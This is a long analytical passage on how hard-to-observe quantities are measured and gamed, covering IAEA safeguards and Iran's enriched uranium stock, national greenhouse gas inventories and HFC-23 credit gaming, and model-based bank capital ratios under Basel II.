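Quantity therefore matters as much as the percentage. In June 2025 Iran had about 6,024 kilograms of uranium at up to 5 per cent and 441 kilograms at up to 60 per cent. By Holdren's ratios, either stock could yield roughly 300 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The larger stock would need about 17,700 more separative work units (SWU), which would take three and a half months at 60,000 SWU a year, the low estimate of Iran's capacity before that month's bombing. The smaller stock would need about 1,500 SWU, which would take nine days. Both times are theoretical minimums, since operators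 would also have to rearrange the cascades.

Inspectors also need to know where the uranium is, as well as its enrichment level and weight, because highly enriched uranium needs so little further work that a small hidden plant could enrich it for weapons. Holdren estimates that 1 per cent of Iran's former centrifuges, or about 200 machines, could turn a quarter of its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium into material for three bombs in four and a half months.

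### Declarations, seals and swipe samples

Safeguards begin with a state declaring to the IAEA what nuclear facilities it has, how they are designed, how much material each holds and what enters or leaves. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh containers, measure their radiation and send small samples to laboratories. The agency also matches each shipment against the receiver's record of it and sends states the results twice a year.

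Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves, so inspectors can rely on earlier measurements without repeating all of them. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Once it breaks, an old measurement no longer shows what is in the container.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might try to deceive inspectors, such as overstating what it shipped out, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing uranium from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Each method falsifies something such as a document or the contents of a room, but leaves the enrichment of the real material unchanged. Short-notice inspections make borrowing harder, and measuring the items exposes the dummies.

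Swipe samples help reveal what a state has left out of its declarations. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with cotton cloths to collect dust, which can contain uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles, so they can detect one highly enriched particle among thousands of reactor-grade ones, which an average of the whole cloth would hide. The particles stick to surfaces for years, so evidence of past enrichment is very hard to clean away.

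Iran refurbished a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, before letting inspectors wipe surfaces there with sampling cloths in 2003, but the cloths still picked up enriched uranium. Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA examine similar parts, and the results supported Iran's account for most of the particles. The measurements were sound throughout, but it took two years to settle where the particles had come from.

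A similar question arose in 2023 at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran had declared enrichment of up to 60 per cent, but samples taken that January contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations when it began producing 60 per cent material there in November 2022. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had not accumulated material at the higher level. In May the agency reported that the information Iran had provided was not inconsistent with its explanation, and that it had no further questions at that stage.

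The explanation was plausible because enrichment can spike briefly when operators start or adjust a cascade. But "not inconsistent" is weaker than "confirmed". Swipe sampling is extremely sensitive to enrichment levels, but a particle cannot show how much uranium a plant made at a given level, so inspectors need material accounts to measure quantity.

### How much uranium can go missing

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For high-enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

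The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn a pure compound of high-enriched uranium into metal bomb parts, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors should therefore check high-enriched uranium every month.

To find out whether any is missing, they draw up a balance:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

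Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 1,000 and ships out 950. Its books should show 450. If a physical count finds 442, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. They may have been stolen, but uranium also clings to the inside of pipes, and every scale has some error. The agency therefore expects a small discrepancy at plants that process gas or powder, and expects none only where operators handle countable items such as fuel assemblies.

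Inspectors need a threshold for raising an alarm. It depends on the standard deviation of the balance, written σ, which describes the typical size of all the measurement errors combined. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest plant will show a loss above 1.645σ about 5 per cent of the time. With the alarm set there, the probability of detecting a real loss L is

p = Φ(L/σ − 1.645),

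where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z.

If σ is 5 kilograms, the alarm threshold is 8.2 kilograms, so the missing 8 kilograms in the example would not quite trigger an alarm. Inspectors would detect a loss of 25 kilograms with probability Φ(3.36), or more than 99.9 per cent. If σ is 15 kilograms, the threshold rises to 24.7 kilograms and the probability of detecting the same loss falls to Φ(0.02), or about 51 per cent. To detect the loss of a significant quantity 95 per cent of the time, inspectors need σ to be no more than 7.6 kilograms.

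Missing uranium is harder to detect at large plants. If errors amount to 0.5 per cent of the uranium-235 that a plant handles, σ is 5 kilograms at a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms and 15 kilograms at one that handles 3,000. Enough for a bomb can therefore go missing from the larger plant undetected, even though its instruments are just as good.

A thief who takes material gradually is less likely to be caught. If σ is 5 kilograms and someone removes 5 kilograms in each of five accounting periods, the chance of an alarm in any one period is only about 26 per cent. The agency therefore also adds up the discrepancies over several periods. It uses cameras and seals too, because a camera can record a cylinder leaving the building however large the plant's measurement errors are.

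Experts agree much less about the significant quantity than about how to measure enrichment. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that people often mistake this quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. Because the IAEA is short of money, any change becomes a political dispute among its members.

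Estimates of how many bombs Iran could make vary for the same reason, although they all start from the same IAEA measurement of 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Goldston estimates that it is enough for about nine bombs, and Grossi says up to ten. Holdren assumes that a bomb takes 20 to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, and gets 11 to 14.

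### Iraq's undeclared programme

This accounting covers only material that a state has declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, mostly with electromagnets, in places that included undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors visited the rooms on their list, and the accounts for those rooms showed no sign of the programme. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the war and the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider access.

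More accurate scales would not have helped inspectors detect a hidden plant. A detection probability of 99.9 per cent applies only to uranium recorded in the accounts, and the calculation gives no probability for such a plant.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, a reform effort to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of its measures needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol report more of their nuclear activities, including research and exports of specialised equipment, and let inspectors visit places beyond the declared facilities. Swipe sampling is valuable on these visits because a few particles can contradict a claim that a building never held enriched uranium.

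The protocol is voluntary, and even with it the IAEA cannot measure the completeness of a state's declarations as it measures enrichment. When the agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it relies partly on having found no sign of undeclared activities. Experts judge this using evidence from many sources, without a calculated error rate. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally until 2006, and again under the 2015 deal until February 2021.

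### The 2015 deal and what counted as stock

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent and from stockpiling more than 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride. Neither limit would have been enough alone. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes almost two thirds of the separative work needed to make it weapons-grade, so an unlimited stock at that level would have left Iran close to many bombs. However, 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contain only 202.8 kilograms of uranium; the rest is fluorine. About 7.4 kilograms of that uranium is uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium.

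The deal gave inspectors unusually good access. They could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request (IAEA, 2025), and instruments at the plants monitored enrichment continuously. The IAEA puts the cost of checking the deal and the Additional Protocol in Iran at 10.4 million euros a year.

Disputes arose over which uranium counted towards the 300-kilogram limit. The agency included material still moving through the centrifuges, but some uranium was in waste or stuck inside the pipes of a plant that made fuel powder. In 2016 and 2017, a commission of the deal's members decided to leave out some material it considered unrecoverable. Iran's official stock then fell by about half, to roughly 100 kilograms of uranium.

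The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, criticised the earlier exemptions, which the commission had made in secret. American officials denied that the exemptions let Iran keep usable material above the limit. Uranium coating the inside of a pipe is poor starting material for a bomb, so the exemptions may have been sensible. But Iran's number improved partly because the parties changed what it included. Laboratory tests cannot settle such a dispute, because a mass spectrometer measures the uranium but not whether it can be recovered.

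The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had 205 kilograms of uranium, above the limit of 202.8. Inspectors could detect an excess of about 1 per cent, but this was an easy test of the system because Iran had announced the breach in advance and did not try to hide it.

Iran reduced inspectors' access before its enrichment plants were attacked. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspections of the workshops that made centrifuges. In June 2022 it removed the deal's cameras and monitoring equipment. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, and were at Fordow on 10 June 2025, so the uranium figures remained reliable while the centrifuge figures became less so.

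### A stockpile that nobody can measure

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The last figures describe Iran's enriched uranium stock on the day the war started. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives a total of 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more highly enriched material, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's information and the plants' operating records. By June 2026, the agency could not provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

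An agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025 was supposed to restart inspections, but Iran declared it void in November. The agency now depends heavily on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

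Isfahan may also be the site of an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the agency about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex. Grossi said in March that the complex probably held a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium. If both are right, the plant and the material it would need may be in the same place, although nobody outside Iran has established that the plant has any working centrifuges.

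Iran gives a security reason for keeping inspectors out. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried that information about its programme could leak, after the United States offered up to 20 million dollars for it. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the agency's board meeting on 19 November, accusing Iran of stonewalling and citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel.

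Nobody has shown that the figure of 440.9 kilograms was false. To fake it, Iran would have had to get false results past weighing, laboratory analysis and checks against years of records, but it can keep the figure out of date just by refusing inspectors access. Refusing has consequences for Iran, since the agency has told it that it cannot rule out diversion without reports and access. But a refusal does not reveal what happened to the uranium, as a failed measurement might. The old figure also remains in use. In November 2026, 17 months after anyone had checked, the Associated Press still wrote that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms.

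If Iran lets the inspectors back in, they can weigh and sample whatever cylinders they find and measure the uranium's enrichment as easily as before. Accounting for all the uranium will be harder. A shortfall of 42 kilograms at 60 per cent, less than a tenth of the stock, would be a significant quantity, and it could be under rubble or in another tunnel. The centrifuges are a worse problem. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to restore its continuous record of how many Iran has made, and a hidden plant would need about 200.

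## National greenhouse gas inventories

Nobody can fit a meter to every exhaust pipe, boiler, cow and rice field in a country, so governments calculate their greenhouse gas emissions and publish the result as a national inventory, which lists the emissions from each source and their total. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own climate targets and report inventories so that others can follow their progress. The inventory total is the metric, the country's real emissions are the regulated quantity, and global warming is the outcome.

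### Activity multiplied by a factor

For each source, a government multiplies activity data, such as tonnes of coal burned or the number of cattle, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that one unit of the activity typically releases:

national emissions = sum of (activity × emission factor).

An inventory combines the gases by weighting each by how much a tonne warms the climate over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane has a weight of 28, but its weight would be more than 80 over 20 years. The parties have fixed the period at 100 years, just as the Montreal Protocol fixes its ozone weights.

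Suppose a country has 10,000 gas wells and assumes that each leaks 2 tonnes of methane a year. Its inventory shows 20,000 tonnes of methane, or 560,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Engineers then test a sample of wells and find an average leak of 1 tonne. The inventory drops to 10,000 tonnes of methane, or 280,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, although the wells leak as much as before. The new estimate may be more accurate than the old one, but it may be less accurate if the engineers tested only wells whose owners let them in, or happened to miss the few that leak most.

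The Paris rules require governments to recalculate earlier years when they change a method, so that the change does not create a false trend. If the country had 8,000 wells in its base year, its estimated methane emissions rose by 25 per cent when either factor was applied to both years. Had it applied the new factor only to the latest year, it would have reported a fall from 16,000 tonnes to 10,000, or 37.5 per cent, while it was drilling more wells. Recalculation does not stop a government from choosing a method that lowers its reported emissions in every year. It also only partly protects the trend in the national total, because a lower factor gives a growing source less weight.

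Governments regularly revise their inventories. The secretariat of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) compiles the figures of the industrialised countries, known as Annex I parties. Its *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) reports that 41 of them changed their estimates for 1990 this year. Leaving out land use, the change was below 1 per cent for 35 parties, and nearly twice as many parties lowered their 1990 figure as raised it. A lower 1990 figure makes later cuts look smaller, so governments do not seem to be revising it to make their progress look better, although the same revisions usually affect recent years too.

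### Tiers, and what reviewers may question

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, publishes guidelines with three levels of detail, called tiers. Tier 1 is the basic default, as the research institute IIED (2023) explains. For fuel burned in engines, the GHG Management Institute teaches that tier 1 uses national fuel supply and assumes average technology, tier 2 divides fuel use by type of technology, and tier 3 generally starts from the activity, such as kilometres driven.

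Higher tiers should be more accurate, but they also let a government choose more of the numbers. A government can hardly adjust the IPCC's default factor, but it controls the survey behind any factor it develops itself. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment notes that many countries modify the standard methods to suit their circumstances, which makes their inventories harder to compare.

The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, which the parties adopted in 2018, requires every country to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. A country may use its own methods if they fit its circumstances better, are consistent with the guidelines and are explained. It should use higher tiers for its most important sources, but may use tier 1 if it lacks the resources. It must estimate how uncertain its figures are. It can mark a source as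 "not estimated" if it gives a reason.

Teams of experts then review the reports. They check methods and documents but take no measurements of their own, and the rules require the process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". A developing country can claim flexibility by saying it lacks capacity, and reviewers are not allowed to question that claim. In nuclear safeguards, the closest equivalent would be checking a plant's books rather than sampling its cylinders.

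### Carbon dioxide and China's coal

Carbon dioxide makes up 81 per cent of industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, excluding land use, and most of it comes from fossil fuels, the best-measured part of any inventory. Almost all the carbon in burned fuel becomes carbon dioxide, so emissions per unit of fuel depend mainly on its carbon content, which a laboratory can test. Fuel is also well recorded because companies sell it and governments tax it. Statisticians can add production and imports, subtract exports and additions to stocks, and compare the result with what power stations, factories and drivers appear to have burned. They can also check imports against the exporting countries' records.

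Those records help less with China, which burns about half the world's coal and mines most of it at home. In 2015 its statistics office revised its figures to show that the country had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than reported, with a difference of about 600 million tonnes for 2012. A national economic census had exposed gaps in the earlier data, especially for small companies.

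The emission factor was wrong too. Zhu Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2015 that emission factors for Chinese coal were on average about 40 per cent lower than the IPCC defaults. They put China's 2013 emissions about 14 per cent below earlier international estimates, even though they assumed higher energy use than China's official statistics showed. The two errors partly cancelled out. China's own statisticians found the missing coal, and their correction made the country look worse, which suggests poor data collection more than deceit. Still, carbon dioxide, the easiest greenhouse gas to count, was badly miscounted for years in the country that emits the most.

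Air measurements revealed illegal production of CFC-11, but they are a weaker check on carbon dioxide emissions because plants and soils exchange far more carbon dioxide with the air than fossil fuels release.

### Methane: the inventory and the air

Methane leaks have no trade records because nobody buys or sells them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates leaks from oil and gas by scaling up measured emissions from activities and components, such as valves and seals. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production* (Rutherford et al., 2021) describes this method and cites a review in which large field studies gave national totals about 1.5 times the official ones.

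Malfunctions explain much of the gap between estimated and measured methane emissions. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez et al., 2017) simulated the emissions of every component on gas production sites in the Barnett Shale in Texas. The total was only two thirds of what other researchers had measured from whole sites. Some equipment releases a lot of methane by design, but not often enough to account for the number of very high readings. The paper attributes the rest to faults. An emission factor based on equipment in working order omits these faults, such as a stuck valve that leaks more than a hundred others.

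Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated that the US oil and gas industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, 60 per cent more than the EPA's inventory showed. They measured emissions from whole facilities from the ground, checked the results against aircraft observations over areas producing about 30 per cent of US gas, and scaled them up to the national level. Omara and colleagues (2022) point out in *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* that the EPA later lowered its own estimate for 2015, which widened the gap to 70 per cent.

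Satellites extend this kind of check to whole countries. The instrument measures sunlight reflected from the ground. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of that light, so their weakness indicates how much methane lies between the ground and space. As with CFC-11, researchers use weather models to find the emissions that best fit the readings, which is called an inversion. They start from an existing inventory, and weight it and the satellite data by how uncertain each is. For a single source,

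estimate = (inventory ÷ a² + satellite ÷ b²) ÷ (1 ÷ a² + 1 ÷ b²),

where a is the uncertainty of the inventory figure and b that of the satellite figure.

Suppose the inventory puts a gas field's emissions at 10 tonnes an hour, with an uncertainty of 5, and the satellite data alone imply 16, with an uncertainty of 3. An inversion that starts from the inventory combines the two into an estimate of 14.4. If clouds or dark ground raise the satellite's uncertainty to 10, the estimate falls to 11.2. An inversion is therefore only partly an independent measurement, and where the observations are poor, its estimate tends to stay close to the figure the researchers started with.

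Sources are also hard to separate in satellite data. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation using high resolution inversions* divides areas responsible for 96 per cent of the world's methane from fossil fuel production into squares about 50 kilometres across at best. A square may contain a coal mine, a landfill and a herd of cattle, and the researchers have to divide any correction to the emissions estimate among them. But the method works without a government's cooperation. Iraq and Libya had not reported their emissions since 2000, so the researchers started with tier 1 estimates and used satellite data to correct them.

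For North America, the result agrees with the ground studies. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* combined about 243,000 satellite readings with daily measurements from 47 surface and tower sites. It estimated US oil and gas methane at 14.8 million tonnes a year, against 8.7 million in the EPA's inventory. It put Canada's emissions 67 per cent above its national report and Mexico's 50 per cent above. The analysis started from the three governments' own inventories, which should have pulled its estimates down, so its finding of under-reporting is more convincing.

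China's inventories, by contrast, appear to overstate methane emissions. The official report for 2014 gave 54 million tonnes from human activity, while *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* estimated 50 million a year for 2010–2017 from satellite and surface data. In *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used daily satellite observations from 2019 to 2024 for the eastern and central regions, which account for about 93 per cent of the country's emissions. They estimated 47.4 million tonnes a year from human activity (range 45.6 to 49.8 million), 13 per cent less than the inventories they used for comparison.

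The independent estimates also disagree with one another. Huang and colleagues put total methane from these regions, including natural sources, at 53.3 million tonnes a year. One global study using a different model gives 47 to 48.3 million, and another gives 58.3 to 68.1 million. Huang and colleagues find that emissions grew by 0.3 million tonnes a year, while one of the global studies finds that they shrank by the same amount. Fewer than ten stations in China measure methane at the surface, so there is little surface data to check these estimates against. If a government promised to cut its methane by a few per cent, satellite studies could disagree about whether it had done so.

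Revisions to inventories can be larger still. EDGAR, a widely used research database of emissions, recently lowered its estimates of China's methane emissions since 2010 by an average of 15.9 million tonnes a year. Most of the change came from better methods for estimating emissions from rice fields, fossil fuels and wastewater. This reduction is larger than the satellite estimate of methane emissions from the entire US oil and gas industry.

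### Fluorinated gases and forests

Fluorinated gases, which industry uses in refrigeration and electrical equipment, make up only 2 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions, but their emission factors can vary widely. The earlier Kyoto Protocol counted a tonne of sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas, as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC guidelines suggest that a factory loses 0.2 per cent of its SF6 where most customers do not need a very pure product, and 8 per cent where they do. A factory making 1,000 tonnes a year would therefore report about 48,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at the lower rate and 1.9 million at the higher. Most of these gases have no significant natural source, so air samples are a good check on them, as they are on CFCs.

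National inventories and global models differ in how much of the carbon absorbed by forests they attribute to humans. Trees are growing faster partly because there is more carbon dioxide in the air. Inventories generally count all the carbon that trees take up on "managed land" as human removal, including this extra growth. Global models usually count only direct effects such as felling, planting and regrowth, and treat a smaller area as managed. Giacomo Grassi and colleagues found in *Nature Climate Change* in 2018 that national reports added up to about 4 billion tonnes less net carbon dioxide a year than the models. These different definitions explained about 3.2 billion tonnes of the gap.

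Both definitions are valid, but adding up national reports and comparing the total with a model's carbon budget makes the world look closer to its goals than it is. Under the national definition, a government can also claim more carbon uptake without planting trees, by labeling more of its existing forest as managed.

Australia's emissions rose by 19 per cent between 1990 and 2024 excluding land use, but fell by 24.3 per cent including it. Land went from releasing 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year to absorbing 52 million. That may reflect a real change in how Australians treat their forests, but land use is also the least certain part of the inventory. Finland's 2026 revision of its 1990 estimate lowered the figure including land use by 13 per cent but barely changed the figure excluding it.

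### Factories that made waste in order to destroy it

The clearest gaming of greenhouse gas numbers occurred where companies could sell credits based on them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries emission budgets and let them buy credits for cuts made elsewhere. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued credits for projects in developing countries, and Joint Implementation issued them for projects in other countries with budgets.

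Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as waste, typically 1.5 to 4 per cent of their output. One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning it could earn 11,700 credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than 1 euro per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for more than 24 euros at their peak in 2008. Nineteen such projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all the credits the CDM issued.

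Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces HFC-23 as a by-product, at 1.5 per cent of that amount. Destroying those 150 tonnes of HFC-23 earns about 1.76 million credits. If the operators let the by-product rate rise to 3 per cent, they earn twice as many. If each credit sells for 10 euros and destruction costs 1 euro per credit, the higher rate earns them an extra 15.8 million euros a year. The extra destruction doesn't reduce emissions, because the factory need not have made the gas, but the buyers of the extra credits can emit another 1.76 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

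In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, the carbon market researcher Lambert Schneider found evidence of this in the CDM's own data, showing that factories made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. A later study by the research group Resources for the Future reached a milder conclusion. Some factories had raised production in their baseline years and earned too many credits, but others had earned too few, and Carbon Pulse reports that the two effects may have cancelled out.

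The Russian case is harder to excuse. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied three Joint Implementation projects at two chemical sites that produced both HCFC-22 and SF6. Two of the projects initially followed a CDM method with safeguards against producing extra waste. In June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste HFC-23 and SF6 rose to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from generating more waste per unit of product, not from higher production. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the sites received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of the credits issued for the periods without safeguards.

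The auditors did not stop the gaming. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that the original project documents said the factories were already destroying some of their HFC-23, and an auditing firm confirmed this. The revised documents said the factories had destroyed none, and a different firm confirmed that too. In some periods, one or both projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated.

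Joint Implementation's own safeguard also failed. A country had to cancel one unit of its emission budget for every credit it issued, so issuing worthless credits would have forced it to make deeper cuts elsewhere. But Russia and Ukraine had budgets far above their actual emissions and could cancel units they would never need. About 95 per cent of the credits came from countries with such a surplus. Kollmuss and colleagues judge that roughly three quarters of all credits did not represent cuts beyond what would have happened anyway, and that the scheme may have let global emissions rise by about 600 million tonnes.

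After the HFC-23 projects attracted wide criticism, the European Union banned their credits from its carbon market and the CDM revised its method. The Russian projects dropped their safeguards while that criticism was at its height.

### Telling error from gaming

A gap between an inventory and atmospheric measurements shows that something is wrong, but not whether it was deliberate. In the Russian case, the best evidence of intent is the timing, because waste rose just when it became profitable. Russia's figures also conflict. The SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, yet the national inventory had never shown more than 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007. Even so, Anja Kollmuss told reporters that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Michael Yulkin of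 Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation.

The American methane gap looks more like honest error, at least in origin. It has a known physical cause, it appears in Canada too, and it does not coincide with a sudden change in incentives. Crude emission factors would also be expected to produce errors in both directions, as seen in the United States and China. But an honest error can persist because it is convenient. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how oil and gas companies have lobbied the EPA to weaken new rules for calculating their methane emissions, while publicly asking it to keep the overall reporting programme. One industry consultant expected some companies' reported emissions to rise four to ten times under the new method, while another expected an increase of about 16 per cent. The gas producer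 EQT named the rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. A company that argues for a low emission factor breaks no law and falsifies nothing, but it can distort the inventory more than it would risk doing with a false report.

### Reporting and monitoring in late 2026

Most countries now report. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) counted 105 parties that had met their reporting obligations by July and 14 that had not. The poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion. The committee can write to late parties and offer help, but it describes itself as non-punitive. Expert teams completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026.

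The United States was the only one of the 43 Annex I parties that had not submitted an inventory by August. In 2025 the EPA failed to publish one for the first time in nearly 30 years, CBS News reported. The agency had prepared the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request. In April 2026 the University of Maryland published its own inventory using the EPA's methods, according to E&E News. The country left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but its withdrawal from the climate convention takes effect only on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026). It must still report until then.

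A university can repeat the multiplication, but it depends on others for the data. Much of the detail about American industry comes from a programme under which large facilities report their emissions to the EPA. In September 2025 the EPA (2025) proposed to end most of this reporting and to suspend it until 2034 for nearly all the oil and gas industry. In February 2026 it postponed the deadline for the 2025 data to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes that some states have responded by expanding their own requirements. If the federal reports stop, satellites will still show roughly how much methane rises from a gas field, but researchers will know less about which companies and equipment it comes from.

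## Bank capital ratios

When a bank's borrowers default, its owners bear the loss first, and depositors are at risk only once the owners' money has run out. A capital ratio measures how thick that cushion is. The Basel standards (Basel I of 1988 and its successors, Basel II and Basel III) define it as

capital ratio = loss-absorbing capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

The capital is mostly shareholders' equity, which the bank never has to repay. Risk weights work much like emission factors in an inventory. The basic minimum ratio is 8 per cent.

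Suppose a bank has capital of 8 and has lent 100 to companies. At a weight of 100 per cent, its ratio is 8 per cent, which is the minimum. If the bank's own model lowers the average weight to 60 per cent, the denominator falls to 60 and the ratio rises to 13.3 per cent, with no change in the loans. With the same capital, the bank can then expand its loans to about 167 before it reaches the minimum. At that point, losing 4.8 per cent of its loans would wipe out its capital, compared with 8 per cent before.

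The ratio is the metric, the risk a bank runs per unit of capital is the regulated quantity, and bank failure is the outcome.

### Why Basel II let banks use their own models

Basel I sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent. A loan to a solid manufacturer needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, but the struggling one paid more interest. Banks could therefore take more risk within a group without changing their ratio.

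The Basel Committee designed Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, to remove that incentive. Banks know their borrowers better than any supervisor does, so weights based on the banks' own estimates should have tracked risk more closely. The committee also wanted to reward banks for managing risk well. It set the formula so that banks using models would need slightly less capital on average, which compensated them for the cost of building the models.

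In the simpler version for company loans, the bank supplies one number, the borrower's probability of default within a year (PD). Regulators fix everything else. The formula first works out what share of such borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) ÷ √(1 − R)].

Here Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the uranium accounts, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and R, between 0.12 and 0.24, reflects how much borrowers tend to default together. A PD of 0.38 per cent gives a bad-year rate of 8.3 per cent and, after adjusting for what the bank would recover and the length of the loan, a risk weight of 65 per cent. A PD of 0.54 per cent gives a risk weight of 76 per cent. Lowering the estimate from 0.54 to 0.38 per cent therefore reduces the capital the bank needs by about a seventh.

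In the advanced version, banks also estimate how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supervisors had to approve every model, and banks had to show that they had already used it internally for at least three years. The economists Anil Kashyap, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein nevertheless warned in 2008 that the system would work only if the estimates were accurate and hard to manipulate.

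### German loans under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans to study Germany's introduction of Basel II, which created something close to an experiment. Of 1,603 banks, 45 applied to use models, and they held about half of the loans. They moved their portfolios to the new rules one at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, the same bank reported a probability of default (PD) both for loans where it determined the bank's capital and for loans where it did not. A PD describes the company, not the loan, so two banks lending to the same company should report similar figures.

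Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimated probability of default (PD) was 1.8 per cent for loans under the model-based rules and 2.6 per cent for the rest. Actual default rates were higher for the model-based loans, at 2.1 to 3.0 per cent a year, than for the others, at 1.9 to 2.6 per cent. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the PD was 22 to 29 per cent lower on the loan where it affected capital requirements.

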